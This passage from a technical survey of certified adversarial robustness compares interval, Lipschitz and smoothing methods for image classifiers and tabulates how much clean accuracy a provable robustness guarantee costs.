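Newer methods apply intervals more sparingly. SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), which Müller and colleagues introduced, uses a smaller box around a point where the network is weak. It works as follows:

1. Choose a fraction λ between 0 and 1, which sets the radius of the small box to λε.
2. Run an attack to find a picture with a high loss.
3. Move that picture back towards the original until a box of radius λε around it fits inside the ball. Call the new centre x′.
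4. Propagate intervals over this box and compute the loss from the resulting margins:

loss = L(intervals over the box of radius λε around x′)

Suppose ε is 8/255, λ is 1/4 and the attack raises one pixel value from 100 to 108. SABR moves the centre of its box back to 106, so the box covers 104 to 108. With λ = 1 the method is plain interval training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

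Shrinking the box reduces the looseness more than proportionally. If a ReLU's input is centred on −2, an interval with half-width 1 runs from −3 to −1, so the output is exactly zero. Tripling the half-width gives an interval from −5 to 1, and the output can be anything from 0 to 1. Trained networks have more inactive ReLUs than active ones, so wide boxes cause many of these extra ranges, which later layers multiply.

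Müller and colleagues tested whether training with the smaller box also conflicted less with accuracy. They compared the direction in which each loss would change the weights with the direction that would most reduce ordinary loss. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.81 for SABR and 0.56 for interval training, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. So part of the conflict between accuracy and certifiability came from the size of the box that researchers chose to propagate.

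MTL-IBP, from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, keeps the full ball but gives the interval loss only part of the weight:

loss = (1 − α)·L(attacked picture) + α·L(intervals over the ball)

This is adversarial training when α = 0 and interval training when α = 1. On CIFAR-10, the best balance between clean and certified accuracy came from an α between 0.001 and 0.01 at a radius of 2/255, and from about 0.5 at 8/255. Verification is harder at the larger radius, so training has to do more to make the network verifiable. Melis and colleagues used a method with the same structure to train a certifiable student, but the first term rewards the student for matching the teacher's output probabilities.

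These losses are no longer guaranteed to be upper bounds on the worst-case loss. In the example with losses of 0.31, 0.37 and 1.31, MTL-IBP gives 0.32 with α = 0.01, below the true worst case of 0.37, and 0.81 with α = 0.5, above it. SABR can also miss the worst picture, because that picture may lie outside its box.

This does not weaken the final certificate, which depends only on a check made after training, when the weights are fixed. In that check, a sound verifier covers the entire ball around each test picture. Both groups used branch and bound. A poor training loss can reduce the number of pictures the verifier certifies but cannot make it certify a false statement. Even a sound training loss would have covered only the training pictures, and the certificates are for test pictures.

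De Palma and colleagues found that the α with the best combined result was often not the one whose training loss best matched the true worst case. They estimated the worst case by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each rival label, which gave a much tighter upper bound. At 2/255 the losses at the best α were too high, and at 8/255 they were below this bound. The interval term seems to help mainly by pushing training towards verifiable networks, and its accuracy as an estimate seems to matter less.

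### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter bounds can do more damage in training than looser ones. They should do less if loose bounds force a network to become too simple. The researchers trained the same convolutional network with five kinds of bound on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and certified it with the bound used in training, at a radius of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored each bound's tightness by how much it could certify for an ordinary network over a range of radii, so a higher score means a tighter bound.

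| Bound used in training | Tightness score | Does the loss change without jumps? | Is it insensitive to small weight changes? | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals at unstable ReLUs only) | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) (intervals for inner layers, CROWN for the last) | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (parallel upper and lower lines) | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% |
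| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% |

Intervals also came first in four of the other five combinations of data and network, and lost the fifth by 0.7 points. Jovanović and colleagues proved that a looser bound could not beat a tighter one if training were perfect. The best network for a strictly tighter bound certifies at least as many pictures, because training could always choose the network that is best for the looser bound. The problem must therefore be in how training searches for good weights.

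They identified two obstacles, one of which is discontinuity. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and consider ReLU(x + w), where w is a weight that training can change. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 0. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line. The version they studied uses the flat line at 0 if the ReLU's input range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and the sloping line otherwise. The computed minimum is therefore 0 when w is 0 or slightly negative, but drops to almost −1 when w is slightly positive. Training follows the local slope of the loss, which doesn't reflect this jump.

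The other obstacle is sensitivity. CROWN and DeepZ draw the upper line of an unstable ReLU with slope u/(u − l), where l and u are bounds that depend on earlier weights, so each layer nests these ratios inside others. For a network with three affine layers of 100 neurons each, the final bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000 in the size of a change to the first layer's weights. Such a function may have many local minima where training can get stuck. With intervals, the same bound is piecewise linear.

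To test discontinuity more directly, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened the intervals. One version widened every interval smoothly, and others widened them by less but introduced jumps. At one setting, the smooth version certified 73.4% of MNIST pictures. A version with few jumps certified 78.3%, presumably because its bounds were tighter. The version with the most jumps also had tighter bounds than the smooth one, but it certified only 11.3%, about the score of a network that always answers "1". This is good evidence that jumps can ruin training. How much each obstacle contributes in the standard methods remains uncertain, and attempts to repair one property of a bound often damaged another.

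Mao and colleagues' work on tightness explains the other half of the paradox. Interval bounds are loose on an ordinary network, but training on them changes the network so that they become much tighter. CROWN's initial advantage then largely disappears. The drawback is the restriction on signs. Mao and colleagues found that how far tightness rises depends mainly on the size of the propagated box. At 2/255, SABR reached a tightness of only 0.182, against 0.803 for plain interval training, but still certified more images. *CTBench*, a later comparison by Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), tuned the competing methods more carefully. In one setting with a small radius, the networks with the lowest tightness had the highest certified accuracy. At larger radii the relationship was weaker, and reducing the pressure toward tightness in the wrong way could lower certified accuracy.

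Better training may also resolve the paradox. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) averages the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps and narrow dips. Combined with tight bounds, this method beat earlier ones on the same network design in many settings. Some of the accuracy lost to interval training was therefore due to the training procedures available, rather than inherent to obtaining a proof.

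### Dividing the margin in Lipschitz networks

A network built from layers that never stretch distances has a known Lipschitz constant of 1, so training does not need to make it easier to bound, but the layers limit how fast its scores can change. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 picture. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The Lipschitz network's margin falls slowly enough to guarantee its prediction within a radius of about 0.24.

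Suppose two pictures from different classes are a distance D apart. Between them, the gap between the scores for their two labels can change by at most √2·D. If the network labels both correctly, their margins therefore add up to at most √2·D, and their certified radii to at most D. With D = 1, the radii could be 0.5 each, or 0.8 and 0.2. No classifier could give both pictures a robust radius of 0.8, because balls of that radius around them would overlap. An ordinary network can still give both pictures very large margins by changing its scores steeply between them, but a Lipschitz network cannot.

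This makes ordinary cross-entropy poorly suited to training Lipschitz networks. Suppose a Lipschitz network labels a picture correctly with a margin of 0.7 over a single rival, enough to certify a radius of almost 0.5. Its loss is still 0.40. An ordinary network could reduce the loss to 0.001 by multiplying all its scores by ten, without changing any answers. The Lipschitz constraint prevents this, so training keeps pushing to enlarge margins that are already sufficient and does less to correct the pictures the network still gets wrong. The network may then underfit, meaning it does poorly even on its training pictures.

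Brau and colleagues describe losses designed for this situation as "allocation policies for a fixed margin budget". The simplest is the hinge loss, which for a margin M and target radius ε is

loss = max(0, √2·ε − M)

A picture stops contributing as soon as the network can certify it at radius ε. A smoother alternative subtracts an offset m from the correct label's score and divides all scores by a temperature t. With one rival label it becomes

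loss = t·ln(1 + e^(−(M − m)/t))

The temperature t determines how strongly training keeps enlarging the margins of pictures that have already met the target m. This strength is close to 1 for a picture far short of the target. For a picture whose margin exceeds m by 1, it is 0.27 when t = 1 but only 0.00005 when t = 0.1. Higher temperatures therefore help at large radii, but Brau and colleagues report that they also reduce clean accuracy more.

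Other losses apply the margin more selectively. GloRo adds an "abstain" label that gets the highest score whenever the network cannot certify its answer, so ordinary cross-entropy penalises uncertified answers as mistakes. EMMA adjusts the offset for each picture according to the closest rival label, instead of requiring the same margin over every label. Logit annealing gives less weight to pictures that comfortably exceed the target, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

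The choice of layers also affects which functions a network can represent. A stack of norm-limited ReLU layers cannot represent even the absolute value |x| without flattening its slope somewhere. Replacing each ReLU with an operation that sorts its inputs solves this, since |x| is the larger of x and −x. Such networks with a single output can approximate any function that obeys the same Lipschitz limit, and so can ReLU networks with suitable shortcut connections. The Lipschitz limit therefore allows a much wider range of functions than early designs could represent, though training still has to find the right one.

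### Networks fitted to a particular verifier

Müller and colleagues checked a series of SABR networks with three verifiers: intervals, linear bounds, and branch and bound. When they trained a network with intervals over the full ball, all three certified nearly the same share of images, because the network was already so simple that a stronger verifier could certify few more. As they shrank the training box, the share that intervals could certify fell quickly. The share that branch and bound could certify rose at first, because the networks became more accurate, and fell only when the box was too small to keep them verifiable.

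A stronger verifier thus permits a more accurate network, but only if the designers train the network for that verifier. De Palma and colleagues similarly expect less precise verifiers to need a larger α, and clean accuracy fell steadily as α rose. Applying a better verifier to an interval-trained network later will not recover the lost accuracy, because training has already removed the necessary distinctions from the network's weights.

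More generally, a system designed to satisfy its verifier takes on the verifier's limits. Intervals cannot track cancellation, so interval training discourages networks from using it, even where it would do no harm. A global Lipschitz bound applies everywhere, so the network's output must change slowly even in regions that contain no pictures. An AI trained to propose only actions its verifier could approve would face the same pressure, and could lose the ability to find safe and useful actions that the verifier could not prove safe.

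## How large is the loss, and has it shrunk?

One of the best certifiable networks for small photographs loses about 3 percentage points of clean accuracy, and another, which guards against larger changes to the image, loses about 41. A fair record of these losses has to separate results by distance measure, radius, dataset and any extra training data.

Measuring the loss also requires an ordinary network for comparison. Papers on certifiable networks mostly compare them with one another, but well-known ordinary networks can serve as baselines. A wide residual network, a standard design from 2016, labels about 96% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. It reaches about 81% on CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures in 100 classes. ResNet-50, from 2015, reaches about 76% on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Newer ordinary networks exceed 85% on ImageNet, so comparing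 with ResNet-50 makes the loss look smaller. The certifiable networks differ from these baselines in design and often in size, so a gap of one or two percentage points means little.

### Changes to every pixel: the ℓ∞ record

Certification first succeeded on handwritten digits. Kolter and Wong's early convolutional network certified about 94% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2026, Melis and colleagues certified 98.5% at that radius, with a clean accuracy of 99.25%. Ordinary networks reach a clean accuracy of about 99.5%, so the best certified accuracy here is about one percentage point lower.

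Colour photographs were much harder. In 2018, Kolter and Wong's group trained a CIFAR-10 network for a radius of 8/255. It labelled only 29% of pictures correctly, where random guessing would get 10%, and was certified on 22%. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues used interval training to raise these figures to about 49% and 32%.

Later methods, including CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, refined the use of intervals. The two newest methods in the tables, CC-DIST and AD-CERT, train a certifiable student network with help from an adversarially trained teacher. CC-DIST comes from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), and AD-CERT from Melis and colleagues. SortNet instead has layers that sort their inputs, and its Lipschitz constant is 1 under the ℓ∞ distance.

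These are the published CIFAR-10 scores at a radius of 2/255, all without extra data:

| Year | Method | Ordinary model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Kolter and Wong's group | 96% | 68.3% | 53.9% |
| 2018 | Interval training | 96% | 70.2% | 50.0% |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 96% | 71.5% | 54.0% |
| 2022 | SortNet | 96% | 67.7% | 56.9% |
| 2022 | SABR | 96% | 79.2% | 62.8% |
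| 2023 | MTL-IBP | 96% | 80.1% | 63.2% |
| 2026 | CC-DIST | 96% | 81.6% | 64.6% |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | 96% | 79.2% | 65.1% |

At 8/255 the record looks different:

| Year | Method | Generated data | Ordinary model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Kolter and Wong's group | No | 96% | 28.7% | 21.8% |
| 2018 | Interval training | No | 96% | 49.5% | 32.0% |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | No | 96% | 46.3% | 33.4% |
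| 2022 | SABR | No | 96% | 52.4% | 35.1% |
| 2022 | SortNet | No | 96% | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| 2023 | MTL-IBP | No | 96% | 53.4% | 35.4% |
| 2024 | SortNet | Yes | 96% | 54.8% | 41.8% |
| 2026 | CC-DIST | No | 96% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | No | 96% | 53.7% | 35.8% |

At the smaller radius, 2/255, standard and certified accuracy have each risen by about 11 points since 2018. Most of that gain came with SABR in 2022, and later methods have added about two points to each. At the larger radius, ordinary ReLU networks have gained only about four points on each measure since the end of 2018. SortNet did better at that radius, but at 2/255 it trails the newer interval methods by about eight points of certified accuracy, and no design leads at both radii.

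The best SortNet score came from adding generated pictures to the training data. *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) used up to ten million pictures from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so the method used no photographs from outside that set. In each pass through the data, 70% of the pictures were generated and 30% were real.

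The extra pictures helped all four Lipschitz designs tested, but the gains nearly stopped after one million pictures, whereas earlier work on adversarial training had found improvements up to 100 million. Generated data made an interval-based method much worse. More data alone therefore seems unlikely to close the gap at 8/255. The gap is wider still on CIFAR-100. The extra pictures raised SortNet's certified accuracy there from 9.2% to 17.3%, but its clean accuracy was only 27.6%, compared with about 81% for the ordinary network.

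### Changes of limited total size: the ℓ2 record

The strongest results come from Lipschitz networks under the ℓ2 distance, usually at a radius of 36/255. That radius allows one pixel value to change by 36 steps out of 255, or every value in a CIFAR-10 picture to change at once by about 0.65 of a step. The ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 allows every value to change by up to two steps. Each radius allows some changes that the other doesn't, so a higher score under one distance does not show that a network is better protected.

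Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with a line of earlier Lipschitz networks, including Cayley, LOT, LiResNet and BRONet. With the 2024 result from Altstidl and colleagues added, the CIFAR-10 record at 36/255 is:

| Year | Method | Generated data | Ordinary model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cayley | No | 96% | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| 2022 | LOT | No | 96% | 77.1% | 64.3% |
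| 2023 | LiResNet | No | 96% | 81.0% | 69.8% |
| 2024 | LOT | Yes | 96% | 81.4% | 69.1% |
| 2025 | BRONet | No | 96% | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| 2025 | BRONet | Yes | 96% | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | No | 96% | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | Yes | 96% | 92.7% | 81.7% |

The last network loses about 3 points of clean accuracy, compared with about 21 for the 2021 design. But it has 512 million parameters, roughly 14 times as many as the ordinary network, so the comparison understates its loss. An ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same data, might score above 96%.

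Much of the improvement came from training and data. The BRONet paper compared seven kinds of Lipschitz layer trained with generated data, and their certified accuracies ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. One of them, LOT, reached 76.4%, about seven points more than Altstidl and colleagues got from the same layer type with their own training recipe.

LipNeXt also needed the extra pictures to benefit from its size. Without them, growing it from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at the larger radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a network learns its training pictures too closely.

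The small accuracy loss applies to a small radius. The network that certifies 81.7% of pictures at a radius of 36/255 certifies 68.6% at twice that radius and 55.8% at three times that radius.

ImageNet shows how much the loss depends on the task. For many years, poor results there were the main criticism of Lipschitz networks. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of two radii:

| Year | Method | Parameters | Generated data | ℓ2 radius | Ordinary model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
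|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LiResNet | 51 million | No | 36/255 | 76% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| 2025 | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 76% | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 76% | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 2023 | LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 76% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 76% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt's accuracy on unaltered images is almost five points higher than BRONet's, but its certified accuracy is only half a point higher. LipNeXt was trained without generated data, which might have raised both scores. Training it for a radius of 1, about seven times larger, lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 16 points. A radius of 1 is still small for ImageNet. At the usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows every color value to change at once by about two-thirds of a step on the 0-to-255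 scale.

Hu and colleagues also measured how accuracy grows with network size, using 400 of the ImageNet classes and a radius of 1. Quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network, and so making it about 16 times larger, raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped less. At a fixed width, going from 8 layers to 32 raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, and certified accuracy was no higher with 128 layers than with 64. At one billion parameters, 32 layers was the best of the five depths they tried.

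Unlike earlier Lipschitz networks, these networks were still improving at the largest width tested. But the gains were small relative to the increase in size. On the full ImageNet collection at a radius of 1, doubling the network from one to two billion parameters added 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.3 points of certified accuracy.

### Why smoothing scores belong in a separate table

Randomised smoothing certifies far more of ImageNet. Two of the strongest methods use a diffusion model to clean the noisy copies before a classifier labels them. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, collected their scores and timed them:

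| Method | Ordinary model | Certified at ℓ2 radius 1 | Certified at ℓ2 radius 2 | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure (2022) | 76% | 67.0% | 42.2% | 36 minutes |
| Denoising with a pretrained diffusion model (Carlini and others, 2023) | 76% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 26 minutes |

At a radius of 1, DensePure's figure is three times LipNeXt's 22.4%, but the two figures measure different guarantees. LipNeXt's certificate is deterministic, while a smoothing certificate like DensePure's has a small chance of being false, which researchers usually keep below 0.1% for each picture. Hu and colleagues argue that even this chance is too high where security is critical.

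The long running times also limit most smoothing studies to certifying 1,000 pictures or fewer. With a sample of 1,000, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about three points. LipNeXt needs only one run per picture, so testing it on a whole collection is easy.

The accuracy loss of the two diffusion methods is unclear because the comparison omits their clean accuracy. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports both clean and certified accuracy for a smoothed network. The figures are 72.3% clean and 32.7% certified at a radius of 1.5 on ImageNet, and 85.4% clean and 44.3% certified at a radius of 0.75 on CIFAR-10. The 72.3% would be within four points of ResNet-50, but it may come from a lower noise level than the certified score. The paper ranks its ImageNet result above all its baselines, but these evidently did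 not include DensePure, which has higher certified accuracy at a larger radius.

Some scores described as certified are not backed by a proof. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that their method reaches 90.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 84.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25, better than the smoothing methods they compare it with. Their formula for the radius needs the Lipschitz constant of a large pretrained network near each picture, which they estimate with a procedure called CLEVER. An estimate that is too low makes the radius too large. Their theorem would give a guarantee if they had a proven upper limit on the constant, but CLEVER provides only an estimate.

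### How much of the progress was better tuning?

Training methods have settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, such as the box size in SABR or the weight on the interval loss in MTL-IBP. Most papers report results for one setting per test, so a new method can look better because its developers tuned it more carefully or preferred a different balance.

*CTBench* compared the competing methods using the same training schedule and verifier, and tuned them systematically. Almost all of them improved on their published scores, and the lead of the newer ones shrank. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR's lead in certified accuracy over a 2021 version of interval training fell from 10.0 points in the published results to 7.6 in *CTBench*. At 8/255, it fell from 0.2 points to less than 0.1.

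Kaulen and colleagues objected that *CTBench* still picked one balance between clean and certified accuracy for each method, often sacrificing a lot of clean accuracy. They set out to trace the whole trade-off curve instead. A network is on the curve if no other network from the same method is at least as good on both accuracies and better on at least one.

Their search covered interval training, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, all with the same seven-layer network. A program chose the settings, trained a network, and used its two scores to decide what to try next. The settings included the learning rate, the length of the gradual start, the radius used in training, and each method's own trade-off weights. For each method and test, the program trained 300 networks in three runs of 100. Exact verification of all these networks would have taken too long, so the program scored them with quick bounds.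 The researchers then ran α,β-CROWN only on the networks along the curve, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Where several networks had nearly the same scores, they verified only one.

For comparison with earlier work, they also picked individual networks from the curves. Each pair below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy:

| Test | Method | As first published | After the search |
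|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Interval training (2021 version) | 66.8% / 52.9% | 71.4% / 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.2% / 62.8% | 82.0% / 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.1% / 63.2% | 80.0% / 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Interval training (2021 version) | 48.9% / 35.0% | 52.6% / 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.4% / 35.1% | 54.9% / 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.4% / 35.4% | 55.3% / 34.5% |
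| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Interval training (2021 version) | 25.9% / 17.9% | 34.2% / 20.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.9% / 20.5% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 37.6% / 26.1% | 39.8% / 30.5% |

Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, on which ordinary networks reach roughly 60% accuracy. The search produced its largest gain on this dataset, raising SABR's clean accuracy by almost 12 points without a new training or verification method. Another MTL-IBP network from the search certified 30.7% of the images, compared with 28.2% for AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues present as the best method on this test.

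At a radius of 2/255, the newer methods remain clearly better than interval training even when all methods are given the same tuning. SABR beats interval training by about 10 percentage points in clean accuracy and 9 in certified accuracy. At small radii, SABR generally gives the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy.

At 8/255, the curves of all four methods lie close together. Each method produces some of the best networks, and interval training and CROWN-IBP are best where clean accuracy is higher. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, with only marginal gains since interval training was introduced. The MNIST result at a radius of 0.3 is consistent with this, since well-tuned interval training certifies 94.0%, the same as AD-CERT to the nearest tenth. Kaulen's study did not include SortNet, so its conclusion covers interval-based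 training but not every certification method.

Published scores as a whole are also somewhat inflated, because researchers commonly choose their settings based on scores on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search, setting aside a fifth of the training images for choosing settings and using the test images only at the end. At 2/255, every new curve lay below the old one, and at 8/255 almost all did. Part of the drop may come from training on fewer images. Even so, users should expect slightly worse results on new images than the published scores suggest.

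Giving the verifier more time made little difference. On CIFAR-10, reducing the limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 left the trade-off curves nearly unchanged. The longer limit certified a few more images but seldom changed which networks were best. For SABR at 2/255, the shorter limit cut total verification time from 1,585 hours to 227. On Tiny ImageNet, the limit had to be about 250 seconds to keep the curves nearly unchanged.

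### How much could be luck?

Training starts from random weights and goes through the pictures in random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and two networks that differ only in their seeds can get different scores. Most papers on certified training report results from a single seed.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test digits, allowing five minutes for each. At a radius of 0.007, certified accuracy averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the ten networks, while clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. On a second task, recognising frost in pictures of Mars, certified accuracy had a standard deviation of up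 to 11.8 points.

Le and Cao compare these figures with the largest improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The biggest was 9.85 points, so they argue that the claimed progress is unconvincing. This conclusion is too strong, because their networks had ordinary training, with nothing to make them robust or easy to verify, while most of the 11 papers are about networks trained for certification. The variation was also greatest at a radius where about half the proofs failed. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained certifiable networks with three seeds, the standard deviation was never above 0.5 points. Altstidl and colleagues estimate that a new seed or a small change in settings can move certified accuracy by about 0.5 to 1 point.

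Variation between random seeds could therefore explain many of the most recent gains, though not a gain of ten points. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is on average 0.37 points higher than that of the best earlier ReLU network.

Differences in set-up can change results more than the choice of random seed. CC-DIST's published certified accuracy at 2/255 is 64.6%, but Melis and colleagues got 59.8% when they trained it in their own software with a different teacher. They acknowledge that further tuning might narrow the difference.

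### Where the gap has narrowed

The next table compares an early result with the best recent one for each test, using baselines of 96% for CIFAR-10 and 76% for ImageNet. The total drop is measured from ordinary clean accuracy to certified accuracy, so it includes the accuracy lost to robustness itself.

| Test | Years compared | Accuracy cost | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | 2021 to 2026 | 21 to 3 points | 35 to 14 points |
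| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | 2018 to 2026 | 28 to 17 points | 42 to 31 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 2018 to 2024 | 47 to 41 points | 64 to 54 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 36/255 | 2023 to 2026 | 30 to 19 points | 41 to 35 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 1 | 2023 to 2026 | 57 to 35 points | 62 to 54 points |

In the first and third rows, the latest figures come from networks trained with generated data, unlike the early ones. The 8/255 row starts from interval training. If it started from the network that Kolter and Wong's group trained earlier in 2018, the accuracy loss would have fallen from 67 points to 41, but about four-fifths of that drop came in 2018.

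The argument from precedent assumes that certification greatly reduces accuracy and that a decade of research has not removed the loss. This is no longer true of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the small ℓ2 radius, if the developer can train a very large network with millions of generated images. It remains true at 8/255 and on ImageNet, where the best deterministic methods lose between 19 and 41 points of clean accuracy.

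## Would a perfect verifier remove the loss?

A perfect verifier, one that settled every case correctly and instantly, would add very little to today's interval-trained networks, because training has already simplified them enough for existing verifiers to prove robustness on almost every picture where it holds. It would help more if developers stopped training networks to be easy to verify and instead certified the more accurate ones that adversarial training produces. The remaining loss of accuracy would then come from making the networks robust.

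### A robust teacher and its certifiable student

The AD-CERT experiments by Melis and colleagues allow a direct comparison, because the adversarially trained teacher and the certifiable student have the same seven-layer design. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher labelled 73.55% of unaltered pictures correctly and 41.99% after attacks. As at 2/255, its certified accuracy was about zero. The student scored 53.69% on unaltered pictures and 36.69% after attacks, and the verifier certified 35.84%. Measured from an ordinary model's 96%, the losses in percentage points are:

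| Part of the loss | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy cost | 22.45 | 42.31 |
| Clean minus attack-tested | 31.56 | 17.00 |
| Proof gap | 41.99 | 0.85 |
| Total | 96.00 | 60.16 |

A perfect verifier could raise the student's certified accuracy by at most 0.85 points. If applied to the teacher instead, it could certify up to 41.99% of pictures, about six points more than the student achieves, and clean accuracy would be almost 20 points higher. The total loss would still be at least 54 points. Some of that loss comes from the seven-layer design, since the 96% baseline belongs to a deeper network.

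Most of the clean accuracy that the student lost was fragile. The share of pictures labelled correctly until an attack changed the answer fell by 14.6 points between teacher and student, while the share labelled correctly even under attack fell by 5.3 points. Losing the fragile answers would still mean fewer correct answers for users who are never attacked.

The interval term in the student's training seems to cause nearly all of this loss. Melis and colleagues also trained students without an interval term to copy a teacher's answers on attacked pictures. At 8/255, the student reached 77.08% clean accuracy, compared with 78.95% for its teacher, which was a different teacher from the one above. The student's attack-tested accuracy was within a point of the teacher's.

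The price of the proof varied widely between tests. The table gives the full AD-CERT student's change from its teacher, in percentage points, and the student's proof gap:

| Test | Change in clean accuracy | Change in attack-tested accuracy | Student's proof gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | −0.22 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | −0.58 | +0.81 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | −9.46 | −4.02 | 3.31 |
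| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −19.86 | −5.30 | 0.85 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | −6.72 | −2.02 | 2.95 |

On handwritten digits, the proof loses almost no accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the proof gap is smaller at the larger radius, but the loss of clean accuracy is twice as large. A small proof gap can therefore mean that training has made the network easier to verify but less accurate.

### Limits of particular proof methods

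If every possible proof method had to be loose, a perfect verifier would be an idle fantasy. The known limits are narrower than that.

The best known is the convex relaxation barrier. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that many fast verifiers belong to one family, whose members replace each neuron with a simple convex shape. For a ReLU, the tightest shape in this family is the triangle described earlier. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds the family allows, on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR, with and without robust training. Even these bounds closed little of the gap between what existing verifiers could prove and what attacks could break.

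The barrier applies only to that family. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced a tighter relaxation that still treats one neuron at a time, and a fast algorithm built on it outperformed the best possible verifier within the barrier. Branch and bound also avoids the barrier but takes more computing time.

Interval analysis has a stricter limit because it cannot track cancellation between neurons. This limit applies only to interval analysis, but it still affects a network trained with intervals, even if a stronger verifier checks the network later.

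Randomised smoothing has difficulty certifying ℓ∞ balls in high dimensions. An attacker who changes each of an image's d values by ε moves the image an ℓ2 distance of ε√d, so smoothing with Gaussian noise must certify an ℓ2 radius at least that large to cover the ℓ∞ ball. At ε = 8/255, the required radius is 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) and 12.2 for an ImageNet image (150,528 values).

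With 10,000 noisy copies and a unanimous vote, the certified radius is about 3.2 times the standard deviation of the noise. The ImageNet picture would need noise with a standard deviation of about 3.8, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A network could reduce this to about 0.54 by averaging over blocks of seven by seven pixels, but the resulting 32 by 32 picture would be no easier to recognise than a CIFAR-10 picture with the noise it needs at the same ε. No formula that uses only the vote shares can certify a larger radius, because the smoothing bound is already exact for a flat boundary. The limit does not apply to ℓ2 balls of a fixed radius, where smoothing has its best results, or to methods that analyse the network's internals.

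These results explain why particular methods fall short, but they don't rule out an accurate network with a tight proof. A perfect verifier would by definition have none of those methods' weaknesses.

### What robustness costs without a proof

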